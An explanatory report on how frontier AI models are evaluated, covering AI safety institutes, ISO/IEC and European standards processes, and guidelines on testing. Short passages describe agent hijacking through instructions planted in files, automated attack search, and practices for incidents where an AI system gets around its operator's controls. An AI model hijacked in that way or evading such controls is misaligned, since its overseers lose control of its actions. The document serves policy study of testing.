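# Technical standards for evaluating frontier AI models, and the part AI safety institutes play in them

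## What is a technical standard, and what is an AI safety institute?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The companies that build them test them for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Since late 2023, several governments have also tested them through AI safety institutes, technical bodies they set up for this work. A technical standard is a document in which interested parties set out an agreed way of doing something. There is only partial agreement on how to test frontier models, and both the institutes and older standards organisations are trying to settle the rest.

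### Four things that people call a standard

In everyday use, the word "standard" can include professional norms and ethical codes. *Introducing AI standards*, a page from the AI Standards Hub, a British information service on the subject, uses it only for documents produced by standards development organisations. These documents, called formal standards, are voluntary and written by consensus. The organisations that adopt them through a formal consensus procedure are called standards bodies. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) work worldwide, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI work in Europe, and IEEE is an engineers' association whose members come disproportionately from the United States.

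AI Standards Hub's *Standards and standardisation* explains that people can use a formal standard as a guide to what they should do, and others can use it to judge whether they did it. Checking whether something meets a standard is called conformity assessment. An outside firm can test and certify a product, or, for many standards, a company can declare that it complies.

A guideline is recommended practice that an institute or agency publishes without going through a standards body's procedure. It can be as detailed as a formal standard, and it usually appears sooner because national delegations don't have to vote on it. Some guidelines later become standards. AI Standards Hub traces the European standard EN 304 223 to the British government's code of practice on the cyber security of AI. ETSI published the standard on 15 January 2026 after national standards organisations voted for it,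 according to the trade magazine IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*.

A company writes its own policy without any outside procedure, and can rewrite it the next month. ASPI's *Technical Standards*, from an Australian policy institute, places such policies among the "self-defined and non-binding" instruments by which industry regulates itself. By contrast, a legislature or regulator imposes a legal requirement and can punish a breach. When a developer claims to test its models "to the highest standards", it may mean any of the four, but often it means its own policy.

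### Five types of formal standard

Florian Ostmann and Christopher Thomas sorted standards into five types by purpose. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) applied their taxonomy to frontier AI.

Foundational and terminology standards define terms. The main AI example is ISO/IEC 22989, which covers concepts and terminology. NorwAI's *ISO/IEC standardization of AI* describes it as a basis for writing other standards.

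Process and management standards cover how an organisation runs itself. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, a company that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 sets up roles, risk processes and cycles of improvement for each stage of AI development. An auditor who checks a company against such a standard looks at its procedures and records, and does not test what its model can do, such as whether it can write working malware.

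Measurement standards define metrics and points of reference. The UK's National Physical Laboratory works on them for AI, according to AI Standards Hub's *Different types of standards*. For example, a standard could specify how to compute an error rate, so that 5 per cent means the same thing when two laboratories report it.

Product testing and performance standards set out repeatable test methods and sometimes a required result. A standard for medical devices, for example, can specify how accurate a device must be before a hospital may safely use it. In AI, KIOS's *Certification and evaluation* lists ETSI's TR 103 910, a February 2025 report on test types, quality criteria and methods for machine-learning systems.

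Interface and networking standards let products from different makers work together. The Model Context Protocol does this for AI models and the outside tools and data they connect to, although it is one of the agent protocols in ITU's report that were developed outside the formal standards bodies.

A standard for evaluating frontier models is both a measurement standard and a product testing and performance standard. Fort merges these two types because they overlap so much in frontier safety, since a test method is of little use until people agree on what its score measures. Such a standard would also take its vocabulary from terminology standards, and any rules in it about who may run a test would be process rules. In 2024 Fort found that standards bodies had worked mostly on terminology and had recently begun to move towards process, and that the types testing depends on needed more work.

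The AI Standards Hub argues that people can agree worldwide on how to describe a risk, but that how much risk is acceptable is a political decision that depends on the country. If that is right, an international standard could specify how to run a test and leave others to set the pass mark.

### How ISO and IEC make a standard

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint subcommittee, JTC 1/SC 42. The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, set out the procedure. The current text, ISO/IEC (2026), is the first that both organisations share in full. According to ISO's director for technical policy, it takes effect on 5 October 2026 (Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*).

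Each country has one vote, cast by a national body such as Britain's BSI. A national body can join a committee as a participating member, which must vote and contribute, or as an observer, which may comment. The AI subcommittee had 48 participating members in 2025, according to the ITU. Companies and safety institutes have no vote of their own, but a national body can nominate their staff as experts. Some outside organisations have liaison status, which lets them comment and help with drafting.

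| Stage | Who decides | What it takes | Default period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members | Two-thirds of votes, plus experts from at least five members (four in committees of 16 or fewer) | 12 weeks |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group | Consensus | None fixed |
| Committee draft | The committee's chair | Consensus among participating members | 8 weeks for comments on each draft |
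| Enquiry draft | All national bodies | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Final draft | All national bodies | The same two conditions | 6 weeks |

A national body that wants an international standard on how to report AI evaluations fills in a proposal form, names a project leader and supplies a first draft or at least an outline. Members then vote on the proposal, and a vote against counts only if the member gives a reason. If the proposal passes, a working group of experts writes the text and sends it to the committee, where national bodies comment on it. The committee must respond to every comment, and new drafts follow until the chair judges that there is consensus.

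In standards work, consensus means general agreement, with no sustained opposition on a substantial issue from any important group with a stake in the standard. It does not require unanimity, and objectors have a right to be heard but no veto.

In the two later ballots, the limit on negative votes can be harder to meet than the two-thirds rule. If all 48 participating members of the AI subcommittee voted and nobody else did, 32 votes in favour would satisfy the two-thirds rule. Yet 13 votes against would sink the draft, even with the other 35 in favour. (Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments.)

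After approval, ISO and IEC publish the standard within six weeks. A committee may skip the committee draft when the experts already agree, and the final draft when the enquiry ballot succeeds and the text needs no technical changes. On the full route, the comment period and the three ballots take 38 weeks at their default lengths, excluding the time spent drafting and resolving comments. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached its final ballot after 36 months, though this limit can be extended once by up to a year. Time that laboratories spend trying out a method and comparing results does not count towards the limit, which helps anyone who wants to standardise a test.

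Committees can also publish lesser documents on a shorter route:

- A Technical Specification suits a subject that is still developing. It may contain requirements, and two-thirds of the participating members voting must approve it.
- A Publicly Available Specification answers an urgent need and passes by simple majority. A committee can use it to adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published, but after six years at most the committee must convert it or ISO and IEC withdraw it.
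- A Technical Report only informs, and may contain no requirements or recommendations.

The committee reviews a new International Standard within five years and then confirms, revises or withdraws it. Each confirmation can last up to 12 years. The committee may start a revision at any time, but the revision has to go through drafting and ballots again. Fort considers the slow process a particular problem for AI.

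### How a voluntary document becomes binding

Lawmakers can give a standard legal force by citing it in a law. The law states a general goal, and the standard supplies the technical detail. Companies like this arrangement because it spares them from having to follow different technical rules in each country, as the International Chamber of Commerce argues in *AI governance and standards* (2025). Two firms can also make a standard binding between themselves by citing it in a contract.

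Whether companies must follow a standard cited in a law depends on the law's wording. A law can require them to follow a named standard. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is less strict. Once the European Commission has cited a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, the standard counts as harmonised, and a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show compliance another way. A standard that has been published but not cited in the Journal does not create this presumption. A draft standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, went out for enquiry in May 2026, and in June iTeh Standards' catalogue page *prEN 18282* still listed it as not harmonised under the Act.

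So far, the mechanism has hardly applied to frontier models. According to Hallensleben (2025), the European standards committee was writing harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act (Articles 8 to 15), while a separate code of practice, which is not a formal standard, covered the duties of providers of general-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55).

### What an evaluation is, and why governments run them

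An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. For example, a tester might plant one security flaw in each of 100 small computer programs, then ask a model to find each flaw and write code that exploits it. A script runs the code and records whether each break-in worked. If the model succeeds on 40 programs, it scores 40 per cent.

That number depends on decisions the tester made. Perhaps the model had one attempt at each program and would have reached 65 with ten. Perhaps it could not run its own code to find errors. Or it may have refused 20 of the tasks because its developer had trained it to turn down such requests. A tester who wants to know what the model tends to do leaves the refusals in the results, while one who wants to know what it can be made to do first tries to get around them. Two testers could publish quite different scores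 for the same model without either making a mistake. Neither score would be enough to decide whether the developer should release it.

Developers were already running tests like this when governments became interested. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article published on the OECD's AI policy site in the months after the May 2024 Seoul AI summit, gives several reasons why governments wanted to be able to test models themselves. Nobody could reliably predict how a new model would respond to unfamiliar inputs or where its abilities ended. Developers' evaluations followed no standard approach to quality and consistency. Some tests involve national security, and only government bodies authorised to handle sensitive information may run them. Governments also needed their own knowledge to base policy on. The British institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid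 advances in AI.

An AI safety institute is a technical government body that tests advanced AI for safety or security, whatever its current name. The British one grew out of a taskforce announced in April 2023 and became the AI Safety Institute that November. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) calls these three the first wave. Their work centred on evaluations, and none of them had regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office does similar testing but is also a regulator that can demand information from developers and penalise them. The American institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a change that IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* attributes to the Trump administration, and the British one is now the AI Security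 Institute.

A first-wave institute had no regulatory powers, so it could not order a developer to hand over a model or to act on a bad result. It could test what developers agreed to show it and publish methods in the hope that others would adopt them. Araujo and colleagues report that some critics were already worried in 2024 that this would duplicate the work of the standards bodies.

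## How did standards become a core function of the first institutes?

Araujo and colleagues compared the mandates, plans and early publications of the first three institutes in 2024. They found that all three were technical government bodies with no regulatory powers and a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI. The institutes therefore had to rely on expertise and persuasion to influence how companies test models.

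The institutes belonged to governments, so companies knew that legislators might force them to cooperate if they refused. Araujo and colleagues think this made companies more willing to share unreleased models. The institutes had no regulatory powers, which kept them small and out of some political fights but made them depend on the companies' goodwill. Press reports in 2024 claimed that some companies had failed to cooperate with the British institute, but the institute denied this.

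### Research, standards and cooperation

Araujo and colleagues sort the institutes' work into three functions: research, standards and cooperation. Evaluation is part of all three. Staff learn what models can do by testing them, tests that work well can become the basis of a standard, and governments that test in similar ways can compare results.

They call standards the more prescriptive function because standards are meant to change what other people do. When an institute runs a test like the earlier one with 100 planted security flaws, finding the score is research. If it then publishes a guideline on how many attempts to allow and how to count refusals, it is telling other laboratories how to run the test. The institute can also use a guideline to tell developers what they should do when a model scores above a certain level.

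The institutes had practical reasons to work on standards. When the British institute described its approach to evaluations in February 2024, it acknowledged that there were no established standards of good practice and set out to build its own process. The formal standards bodies were slow, and Araujo and colleagues argue that the institutes could provide them with money and scarce expertise.

The American institute also had the backing of a presidential order. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a coordinated effort on AI standards and told the Commerce Secretary to plan how the United States would promote them abroad. In the plan, published in July 2024, NIST listed measurement methods among the subjects that were urgent and ready for standardisation. But it warned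 that some test protocols might need more work first, such as those for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

Much of this was still only planned in the autumn of 2024. By then, only the British institute had published substantial work on concrete evaluations, so Araujo and colleagues had to rely heavily on the institutes' stated plans.

### Developing a standard and setting one

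Araujo and colleagues divide standards work into two stages. The first is developing a standard, which means identifying good practice and writing it up as a guideline. The second is setting the standard, which means helping turn the guideline into an actionable rule, often an enforceable one. Setting includes rules backed by a regulator as well as adoption by ISO or IEC.

| Body | Parent organisation | Funding reported in 2024 | Main standards work by October 2024 |
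|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £100 million until 2030 | Tests and the Inspect software |
| US institute | NIST | $10 million for 2024/2025 | Draft guidelines on misuse |
| Japanese institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear | Comparison of Japanese and American guidelines |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | €46.5 million for setting up | Code of practice under the AI Act |

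The British institute worked almost entirely on development. Its testers examined whether models could help with cyber-attacks, had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used to cause harm, or could act on their own in ways people would find hard to control. They also tested whether users could get around the models' safeguards. The institute released its testing software, Inspect, as open source. Inspect is a harness, meaning software that feeds tasks to a model, gives it tools and records the results. A laboratory that adopts Inspect also adopts many of its conventions, so a popular harness can spread a common way of testing without a committee vote.

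According to Araujo and colleagues, Britain left setting standards to the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads. "Setting" is a loose description, because the Hub is an information service and BSI holds Britain's vote at ISO and IEC.

The American institute was closer to a standards organisation from the start. In July 2024 it published draft guidelines on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. The draft described the main kinds of threat, how a developer might define the level of risk at which it has to act, and how to prevent model theft. Araujo and colleagues place the United States among the jurisdictions with the most concrete plans to set standards, but they acknowledge that the country was not really setting any yet.

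Japan announced that its institute would survey the field, examine other people's evaluation methods and help create standards, but do no research and development. The institute also published a crosswalk between Japan's AI guidelines for business and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling AI risks. The crosswalk matches corresponding parts of the two documents, so a company that follows the Japanese guidelines can see how much of the American framework it already covers. Araujo and colleagues say this may count as setting standards, but it seems closer to developing them, since a crosswalk adds no rules and binds nobody.

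The EU AI Office differs from the first-wave institutes because it has a law to enforce. It organises the code of practice for general-purpose models, and a company that does not follow the code has to show by other, more burdensome means that it complies with the AI Act. Araujo and colleagues also credit the Office with driving harmonised standards, although the European standards bodies write them. By Araujo and colleagues' own definition, none of the three first-wave institutes had clearly set a standard by October 2024. The EU AI Office, a regulator, was the only body turning recommended practice into something enforceable.

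### Britain: a bigger institute that mostly tests

In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Evaluation remained the institute's main activity.

The British institute's budget appears to have grown a good deal. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts the American centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 commentary in Transformer, says the British institute has more than three times the American centre's staff and almost six times its funding, or a little under $60 million. Even the lower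 estimate is far above the £15 million or so a year that the £100 million of 2024 would have provided if spread evenly to 2030, though these figures may not all count the same spending.

The institute's test results also reach developers. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute discovered, but none from the American one. The American institute shares results with developers in confidence, so this is weak evidence about its work. Transformer also reports that the British institute contributes to regulatory regimes and works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

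Britain has put far more money and staff into developing test methods than it had in 2024. There is much less evidence that its institute has started setting standards. It influences other testers mainly through the tests it runs and the software it gives away.

### The United States: a new name and a narrower purpose

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), replacing "safety" with "standards" in its name. His statement made this change confusing. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

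CAISI's new tasks suggest that he objected to standards that constrain companies. The center was to help industry write voluntary standards for the security of AI systems, especially against cyber-attacks and the misuse of biology and chemistry. It was also to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security, and look for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign models. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* adds that CAISI would represent the United States in international talks on AI governance. Much of the testing work carried over, including the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of federal agencies that the old institute set up in November 2024 to test models for national security risks.

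Inside NIST, though, CAISI does only part of the standards work. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for CAISI, including the adoption of American AI, competition with China and the protection of American AI from adversaries, without mentioning standards writing in any of them. It listed leadership in technical standards under the Information Technology Laboratory, an older part of NIST. NIST is also running a pilot project in which its staff draft a standard, collect public comments and then offer the text to a standards body. One of the project's first two outlines was on testing and evaluation. CAISI writes guidelines for evaluators and developers, which makes it mainly a developer of standards in Araujo and colleagues' sense.

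In early 2026 CAISI published draft guidelines on automated evaluations (NIST AI 800-2) and took comments on them until 31 March. NIST also published one document on the statistics of evaluation results and another on monitoring AI systems after release. In October CAISI issued ten voluntary practices with two federal security agencies, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices cover how developers can prepare for, detect and contain incidents in which an AI system gets around its operator's controls during training or testing. On 24 November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a further draft for public comment. Uplift is how much more a person can do on a task with a model's help than without it.

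"SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. For now, the order gives both terms the same legal definition. CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's main government contact for testing.

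### Standards for AI agents

CAISI's most explicit standards programme is its AI Agent Standards Initiative, announced in early 2026. An agent is an AI system that takes actions to carry out tasks, such as opening files and sending emails. NIST says the initiative should make agents secure enough for people to adopt with confidence and able to work with one another. Only the first goal calls for evaluation standards, since the second is a matter for interface standards.

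The security half builds on earlier tests by CAISI and its predecessor. Staff studied hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read. They built a copy of an office software suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They published first results in January 2025 and released improved test code for other evaluators to use.

CAISI then built a system that searches for attacks automatically. It starts with some attacks, keeps and varies the ones that work best, and measures how much effort it takes to break each model. NIST concludes that security benchmarks often make models look more robust than they are against an attacker who adapts. A standard with a fixed list of attacks would have the same weakness, so a standard might have to specify how hard testers should search.

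CAISI also asked the public how to secure agents and received about 400 submissions. As of March 2026, it had not yet published its guidelines on agent security. The October practices on incidents cover part of the subject, but mostly concern what to do after an agent has misbehaved.

### More tests, fewer published results

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let government evaluators examine models before and after release, in classified facilities if necessary. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The old institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit its new instructions. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to EIN Presswire's *CAISI Signs Agreements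 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a repost of the official announcement.

Forty evaluations is a lot of practice for a small office, but other laboratories can't learn from the number alone what the testers did or how well it worked, and outsiders have since been able to see less. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed the details of the new agreements from its website later in May without explanation, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The reports on particular models stopped, but new guidelines came out in October and November, so the ABC News story in November, which said the centre had stopped publishing its research, is too broad if "research" includes guidelines. Other evaluators can therefore read the centre's advice on how to test, but they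 can't check it against new examples of the centre's own testing.

Partners now release some tests. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership with the centre that began in February 2025. It has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they typically answered about half the questions correctly, while the best managed about 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. These are the company's own figures, and it keeps the test data private so that developers cannot train models on it, which also makes the results harder for others to reproduce.

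The centre's methods may also gain influence through government purchasing. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) reports that in March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, develop ways for agencies to assess AI tools. If agencies wrote those methods into contracts, suppliers would have to follow them.

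Funding has not kept up with any of this. The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, which would give the centre a basis in law and $20 million a year, but in November the centre was still receiving $10 million. The bill's sponsor thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

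The centre also lacked a permanent director. The White House removed one director in April, within days of his appointment, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political staff could alter or tone down findings, while others think the connection could bring the centre more prominence and money.

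On balance, American guidelines have grown in number and range since 2024. The old institute published two drafts of its misuse guidelines and a final report on AI-generated content. Its successor has published documents on automated tests, agents, incidents and uplift, though several are drafts or short lists of voluntary practices. It is less clear that the centre, with a flat budget and no new model reports, can test its advice properly and show others that it works.

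### Japan and the International Network

Japan's institute moved from plans to guidelines in September 2024, when it published *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* and *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety*. The first sets out what an evaluator should look for, and the second explains how to plan and carry out an attack on an AI system. These guides went beyond the surveys and the crosswalk that Araujo and colleagues described, so Japan's standards work grew at first. Its growth since then is hard to judge, because Araujo and colleagues could not establish the institute's budget even in 2024.

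Japan also belongs to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which the institutes now develop methods together. Governments agreed to create the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to NIST's *FACT SHEET*, they chose four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development.

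By then the members had tried a joint test. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led an evaluation of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which covered academic knowledge, hallucination and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. This gave the Network a practical reason to agree on procedures, since two members might otherwise report different abilities for the same model.

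By February 2026 the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It had the same ten members, but NIST now described its purpose as strengthening the science behind AI evaluation. Its 2024 mission statement had referred to a shared understanding of safety risks and ways to reduce them. As in the United States, the group dropped "safety" from its name while its work on testing became more specific.

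The Network published its first list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations on 13 February 2026. The list grew out of a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, where members talked with companies and technical organisations. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the agreement preliminary, but ten members had moved from a general aim to shared technical advice in about 15 months, without the national ballots that a formal standard needs. NIST says that the result reflects much of CAISI's own work, including its draft guidelines, and that CAISI will keep using the Network's discussions to advocate for American interests.

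## What have the formal standards bodies produced for AI?

The formal standards bodies work under stricter rules than the International Network. Most of their AI documents cover how a company should organise its work or how to plan tests in general, and none of the main ones gives a method for testing whether a frontier model can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon.

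### ISO/IEC 42001: checking how a company works

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI work, and outside firms sell certificates to companies that meet it. In *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), SGS, one of those firms, calls ISO/IEC 42001 the world's first standard for AI management systems.

Suppose a developer has a written procedure for testing each new model's hacking skills, records every test and has a manager review the results. An auditor could approve this process even if the test gave the model only one attempt at each task, when a real attacker would let it try hundreds of times. The certificate would show that the developer runs its tests in an orderly way, but not that the tests are good.

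Certifying companies still has an advantage over certifying models, because a company's procedures usually change more slowly. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, with bias in large language models as their case study. Some experts pointed out that developers keep changing their models, so a model's certificate might lose its value soon after an auditor issues it. Roberts and Ziosi also found that companies, including Anthropic, were beginning to use ISO/IEC 42001, but that take-up of international AI standards was otherwise low.

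### ISO/IEC 42119: testing AI systems

The ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI is also writing a series on testing, ISO/IEC 42119. It builds on ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an older software testing series. The four parts below are Technical Specifications, not full standards.

| Part | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation | Draft in January 2026 |
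| 7 | Red-teaming | Approved project, unpublished in August 2026 |
| 8 | Quality of generative systems that turn text prompts into text | Working-group draft in June 2026 |

According to ISO (2025), Part 2 explains how to apply the older software-testing series to AI. The tester chooses tests based on the particular system's risks. For example, a tester worried about bias in software that ranks job applicants might start by checking which groups are missing from the training data. The 34-page document costs 159 Swiss francs. Fort notes that ISO and IEC fund themselves partly through such sales, which keeps their standards from some of the people who could use them. By contrast, NIST's guidelines and the British institute's Inspect software are free.

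Part 3 covers verification and validation, or checking that a system meets its specification and suits its intended use. According to SGS, it will describe approaches including simulation and formal methods (mathematical proofs about how a system behaves). Such checks work best when designers can state in advance what a system should do, which is hard for a general-purpose model.

Part 7 will give guidance on red-teaming, covering how to choose routes of attack, plan and run the exercise, and report the findings. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, ISS, gives 15 April 2025 as the date ISO and IEC registered the project. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, still listed it as an approved project in August 2026. Because the guidance has to suit every type of AI system, it is unlikely to explain in detail how to test, for example,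 whether a chatbot will help plan a chemical attack.

Part 8 is the most relevant to frontier models, since many of them take a written prompt and produce text. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, reports in *Infocomm Media Development Authority proposed International standard on quality assessment* that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority proposed it in April 2026, but DIN gives the project's start date as 12 September 2025. According to ISO, a working group had prepared a draft by June 2026.

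BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* contains the text of the proposal. Its drafters call current methods "fragmented" and claim that developers increasingly want a standard. They cite the institutes' joint tests, the Japanese institute's red-teaming guide and Inspect, so the institutes' work is already reaching the people who write formal standards.

The drafters plan for Part 8 to specify what an assessment should cover, but not to set numbers such as a minimum number of prompts. Two laboratories could therefore both follow Part 8, allow different numbers of attempts and report scores as far apart as the 40 and 65 per cent in the earlier example. The red-teaming in Part 8 also covers only attacks through prompts, not data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the material a model learns from.

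The drafters' list of risks includes false statements, toxic language, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data. They mention misuse in general terms, but neither their proposal nor the scope of any other part names dangerous capabilities such as hacking or weapons design. An agent that attacks a network by running commands might not count as a text-to-text system.

ISO and IEC do not set their own agenda, as Fort points out, so a member would have to propose a standard on dangerous capabilities.

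### IEEE, ETSI and China's TC260

IEEE has a standard on handling bias, IEEE 7003-2024, and Roberts and Ziosi report that its P3419 project will set criteria for evaluating large language models. ETSI has a 2025 report on methods for testing machine-learning systems and a standard on AI cyber security, EN 304 223. That standard covers protecting AI systems from attackers, not testing whether a model could carry out an attack itself.

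China's national standards committee, TC260, also writes its own documents on testing AI, and it can publish them without other countries' votes.

### Europe's harmonised standards

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company following a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, so authorities who doubt that it meets the legal requirements have to show that it doesn't. The Commission therefore checks a published standard against the AI Act before citing it in the Official Journal.

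CEN and CENELEC write these standards in a joint technical committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. The Commission asked them for standards in ten areas:

- risk management
- data quality
- record keeping
- information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

Several of these could involve tests, but the European Commission's formal request concerns high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or law enforcement. A standard on accuracy might cover how often a hiring tool misjudges applicants, but it would not cover whether a general-purpose model can help design a pathogen.

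JTC 21 is well behind schedule. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. In 2025 it issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026. The timeline put the first mature drafts in the last quarter of 2025, months after the original deadline.

The first standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires of companies that provide high-risk systems, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026, about 15 months after the original deadline, and its legal effect as a harmonised standard to 14 October. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. EN 18286 is Europe's first harmonised AI standard,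 but like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how a company runs its work and does not give testers a way to measure what a model can do.

Some of the delay was outside the committee's control. The EU did not publish the AI Act until July 2024, so JTC 21 spent more than a year preparing standards for a law that was not yet final. It also could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management, because the European Commission found that the international standard's goals and definitions did not match those of the Act.

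In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked a small group to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also let a draft skip its final vote if the earlier public enquiry went well. In that case, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), JTC 21 publishes the standard and deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version.

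The EU then delayed some of the law's protections to give the standards more time. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that became applicable on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI safety components in products now start on 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The law's opening recitals on EUR-Lex refer to "the delayed preparation of standards".

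### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

None of the ten areas covers general-purpose models. Article 40 of the AI Act provides for standardisation requests on those models "as applicable" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). But in November 2025 the Commission was in no hurry to make one because it first wanted to see how the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice worked, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in the trade publication MLex. Bertuzzi warned that this could leave developers without legal certainty until at least 2030.

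*An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the Code is meant to serve until European standards exist. The final version came out on 10 July 2025. Each chapter contains commitments and measures that a developer can take to meet them. The Safety and Security chapter is for developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, and its Appendix 3 covers model evaluations. No harmonised standard covers these evaluations, so a frontier developer has to look in the Code to find out what Europe expects of its tests.

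The European Commission and the EU's AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that developers can use the voluntary Code to show that they meet their legal duties. However, the Commission reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, so the burden of proof stays with a developer that follows the Code.

Waiting gives developers and regulators time to find out which of the Code's measures work before a committee writes them into a standard that is hard to change. But Bertuzzi notes that advances in technology could still undermine the standards by the time they arrive.

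### Is formal standardisation too slow?

The table compares the dates of three formal projects with those of two documents that did not go through a standards body. The dates mostly support the complaint that formal standardization is slow, though the comparison is rough because the starting points differ.

| Document | Counted from | Published | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (overview of AI testing) | Project registered, February 2022 | November 2025 | 45 months |
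| EN 18286 (quality management) | First EU request, May 2023 | July 2026 | 38 months |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 (red-teaming) | Project registered, April 2025 | Not by August 2026 | At least 16 months |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Act published, July 2024 | July 2025 | 12 months |
| International Network's testing practices | First meeting, November 2024 | February 2026 | 15 months |

ISO and IEC registered the project that became Part 2 of the testing series on 21 February 2022, under an earlier number, according to the standards catalogue Genorma. OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months later. Roberts and Ziosi say ISO takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop a standard. This project took more than 36 months, although a Technical Specification goes through a shorter process than a full standard.

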